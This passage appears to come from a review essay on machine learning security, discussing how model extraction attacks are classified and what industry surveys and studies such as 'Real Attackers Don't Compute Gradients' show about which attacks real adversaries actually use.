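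Surveys organized by the attacker's goal often group attacks from both sides of this boundary. In their systematic survey of model extraction, Zhao and colleagues describe the attacks as typically relying on black-box queries, but their introduction also includes attacks through electromagnetic signals and cache timing. All of these attacks can produce a copy of the model, so the grouping makes sense for a company estimating what theft would cost. It is less useful for choosing a defense, since monitoring queries won't reveal someone measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals.

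Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, demonstrate attacks on compound AI systems that combine system-level and algorithmic weaknesses.

### What real attackers use

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Of these, 24 said they had seen someone or something get around an AI system:

| What they described | Replies |
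|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the five replies about machine learning attacks are uncertain. Two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The most detailed reply described workers who feared automation and sabotaged the training labels they were supposed to provide. Participants named ordinary security problems as their main security worries more often than attacks on machine learning.

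Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, so these figures can't show how common attacks are across industry. The survey probably also missed some attacks. No participant reported membership inference or model stealing as an incident, but both can be done entirely with normal-looking queries, which a company may never recognize as an attack.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers prefer simpler methods than those in most research papers. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's deep-learning detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data.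 In a small sample of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

Their other cases help explain why. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and few malicious actions reach the last layer, which uses deep learning. An attacker may get no immediate response and may not know that a model was involved. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal also has to consider how long it takes.

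The phishing sample would have missed any adversarial example that worked perfectly. The company had sent those pages to human experts because its detector was uncertain, and such an example would have made the detector confident that the page was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, repeats that no concrete evidence of such an attack exists, but cites the 2023 paper instead of newer incident data.

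The title's claim is also narrower than it may sound, because a phisher who changes a logo until a detector misses the page is carrying out an algorithmic attack, whether or not they compute gradients. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same 9,000 pages as evidence that real attackers do evade machine learning. It overstates this evidence by saying that all the pages evaded the detector, which had only returned uncertain results for them.

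The distillation campaigns reported in 2026 are stronger evidence that an algorithmic attack now happens at scale, although outsiders can't fully check who was responsible. These campaigns fit Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost, because the operators didn't need gradients. They don't show how often anyone uses membership inference, parameter recovery or side channels. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues' list of software vulnerabilities shows that the flaws existed, but not how often attackers exploited them.

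Apruzzese and colleagues recommend judging defenses by what an attack would cost and how likely it is. They consider a defense useful even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By that reasoning, a hospital should secure its accounts and update its software before it pays for adversarial training. A company that sells devices containing a valuable model has more reason to worry about attackers measuring the device's power use, because every customer has physical access to the hardware.
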